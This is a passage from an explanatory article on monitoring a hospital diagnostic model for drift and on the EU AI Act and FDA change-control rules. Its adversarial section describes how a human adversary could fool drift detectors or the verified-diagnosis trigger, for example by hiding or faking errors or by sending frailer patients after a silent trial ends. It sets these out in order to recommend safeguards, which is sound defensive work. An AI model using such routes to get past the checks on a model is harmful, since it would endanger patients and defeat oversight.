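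The measure is more useful to the hospital if the modeller counts the records that will come from the second hospital. With the first 50 verified old patients there, the detection error probability for an error of 0.40 is 0.23, so monitoring could easily miss the error. With 200, the probability is 0.07. If a change could do serious harm before the hospital has 200 verified cases, the set should include that change from the start. The modeller can leave out a change that monitoring would reveal in time, if someone will act on the result.

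### When someone wants to mislead the monitoring

Verified diagnoses are slow and expensive to obtain, so many organisations also run drift detectors, which are programs that compare recent data with older data and raise an alarm when the distribution changes. A detector that uses only the recorded inputs can't detect changes in frailty if nobody records it.

Drift is harder to detect when an adversary causes it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) pointed out that most detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed model, although an adversary chooses changes in response to that model. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that many common detectors can miss real drift entirely, and that combining different detectors reduces this weakness. An adversary can also provoke false alarms. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection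 under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that data made to look like a new trend can misdirect a model that updates itself and use up an organisation's limited supply of verified labels. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that conditions are unchanged, and an alarm is a reason to investigate before retraining the model on the new data.

The trigger based on verified diagnoses is harder to manipulate, but only if the adversary can't edit those diagnoses. If the model's true error on old patients is 0.40, it will misdiagnose about 80 out of 200. If the adversary can hide ten of those errors, the expected count falls to 70, just below the trigger of 71, and the chance of withdrawal drops from 91% to about 47%. If he wants the hospital to abandon a good model, he can add ten fake errors to the expected 60, which raises the chance of withdrawal from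 5% to about 47%. The people who verify diagnoses should therefore work from original scans and samples, and should keep their results where neither the developer nor the referring clinics can change them.

An adversary can also wait until the silent trial ends. For example, a clinic that knows the end date can send its ordinary patients until then and its frailest ones afterwards. The hospital should therefore keep verifying a random sample of cases for as long as it uses the model, and keep secret which cases it checks.

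### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires several of these steps in general terms. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of normal use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that could be expected from ordinary human behaviour. Their systems must be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, with protection against altered training data where appropriate. Providers must also monitor performance after sale. The Act does not require them to define an uncertainty set or specify how large a shift they must consider. A clinic that redirects its frailest patients is a difficult case for the law, because the hospital is using the model as intended and nobody has hacked a computer.

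Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. A diagnostic model will usually fall under the later date. The Omnibus also revises the rules on monitoring after sale, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, reports that a European Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the separate rules for medical devices the main framework for medical AI.

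In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final but non-binding guidance on predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes how it intends to change a model, for example by retraining it on new data, how it will test each change, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Draft guidance from January 2025, also non-binding, covers the whole life of an AI device and encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor its performance in use.

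Under a change control plan, as with the hospital's trigger, the manufacturer has to state its tests before it knows the results. But the plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes to the model. If the patients become frailer and the model stays the same, the plan may not require any action, and the hospital will notice the change only if somebody is checking the diagnoses.
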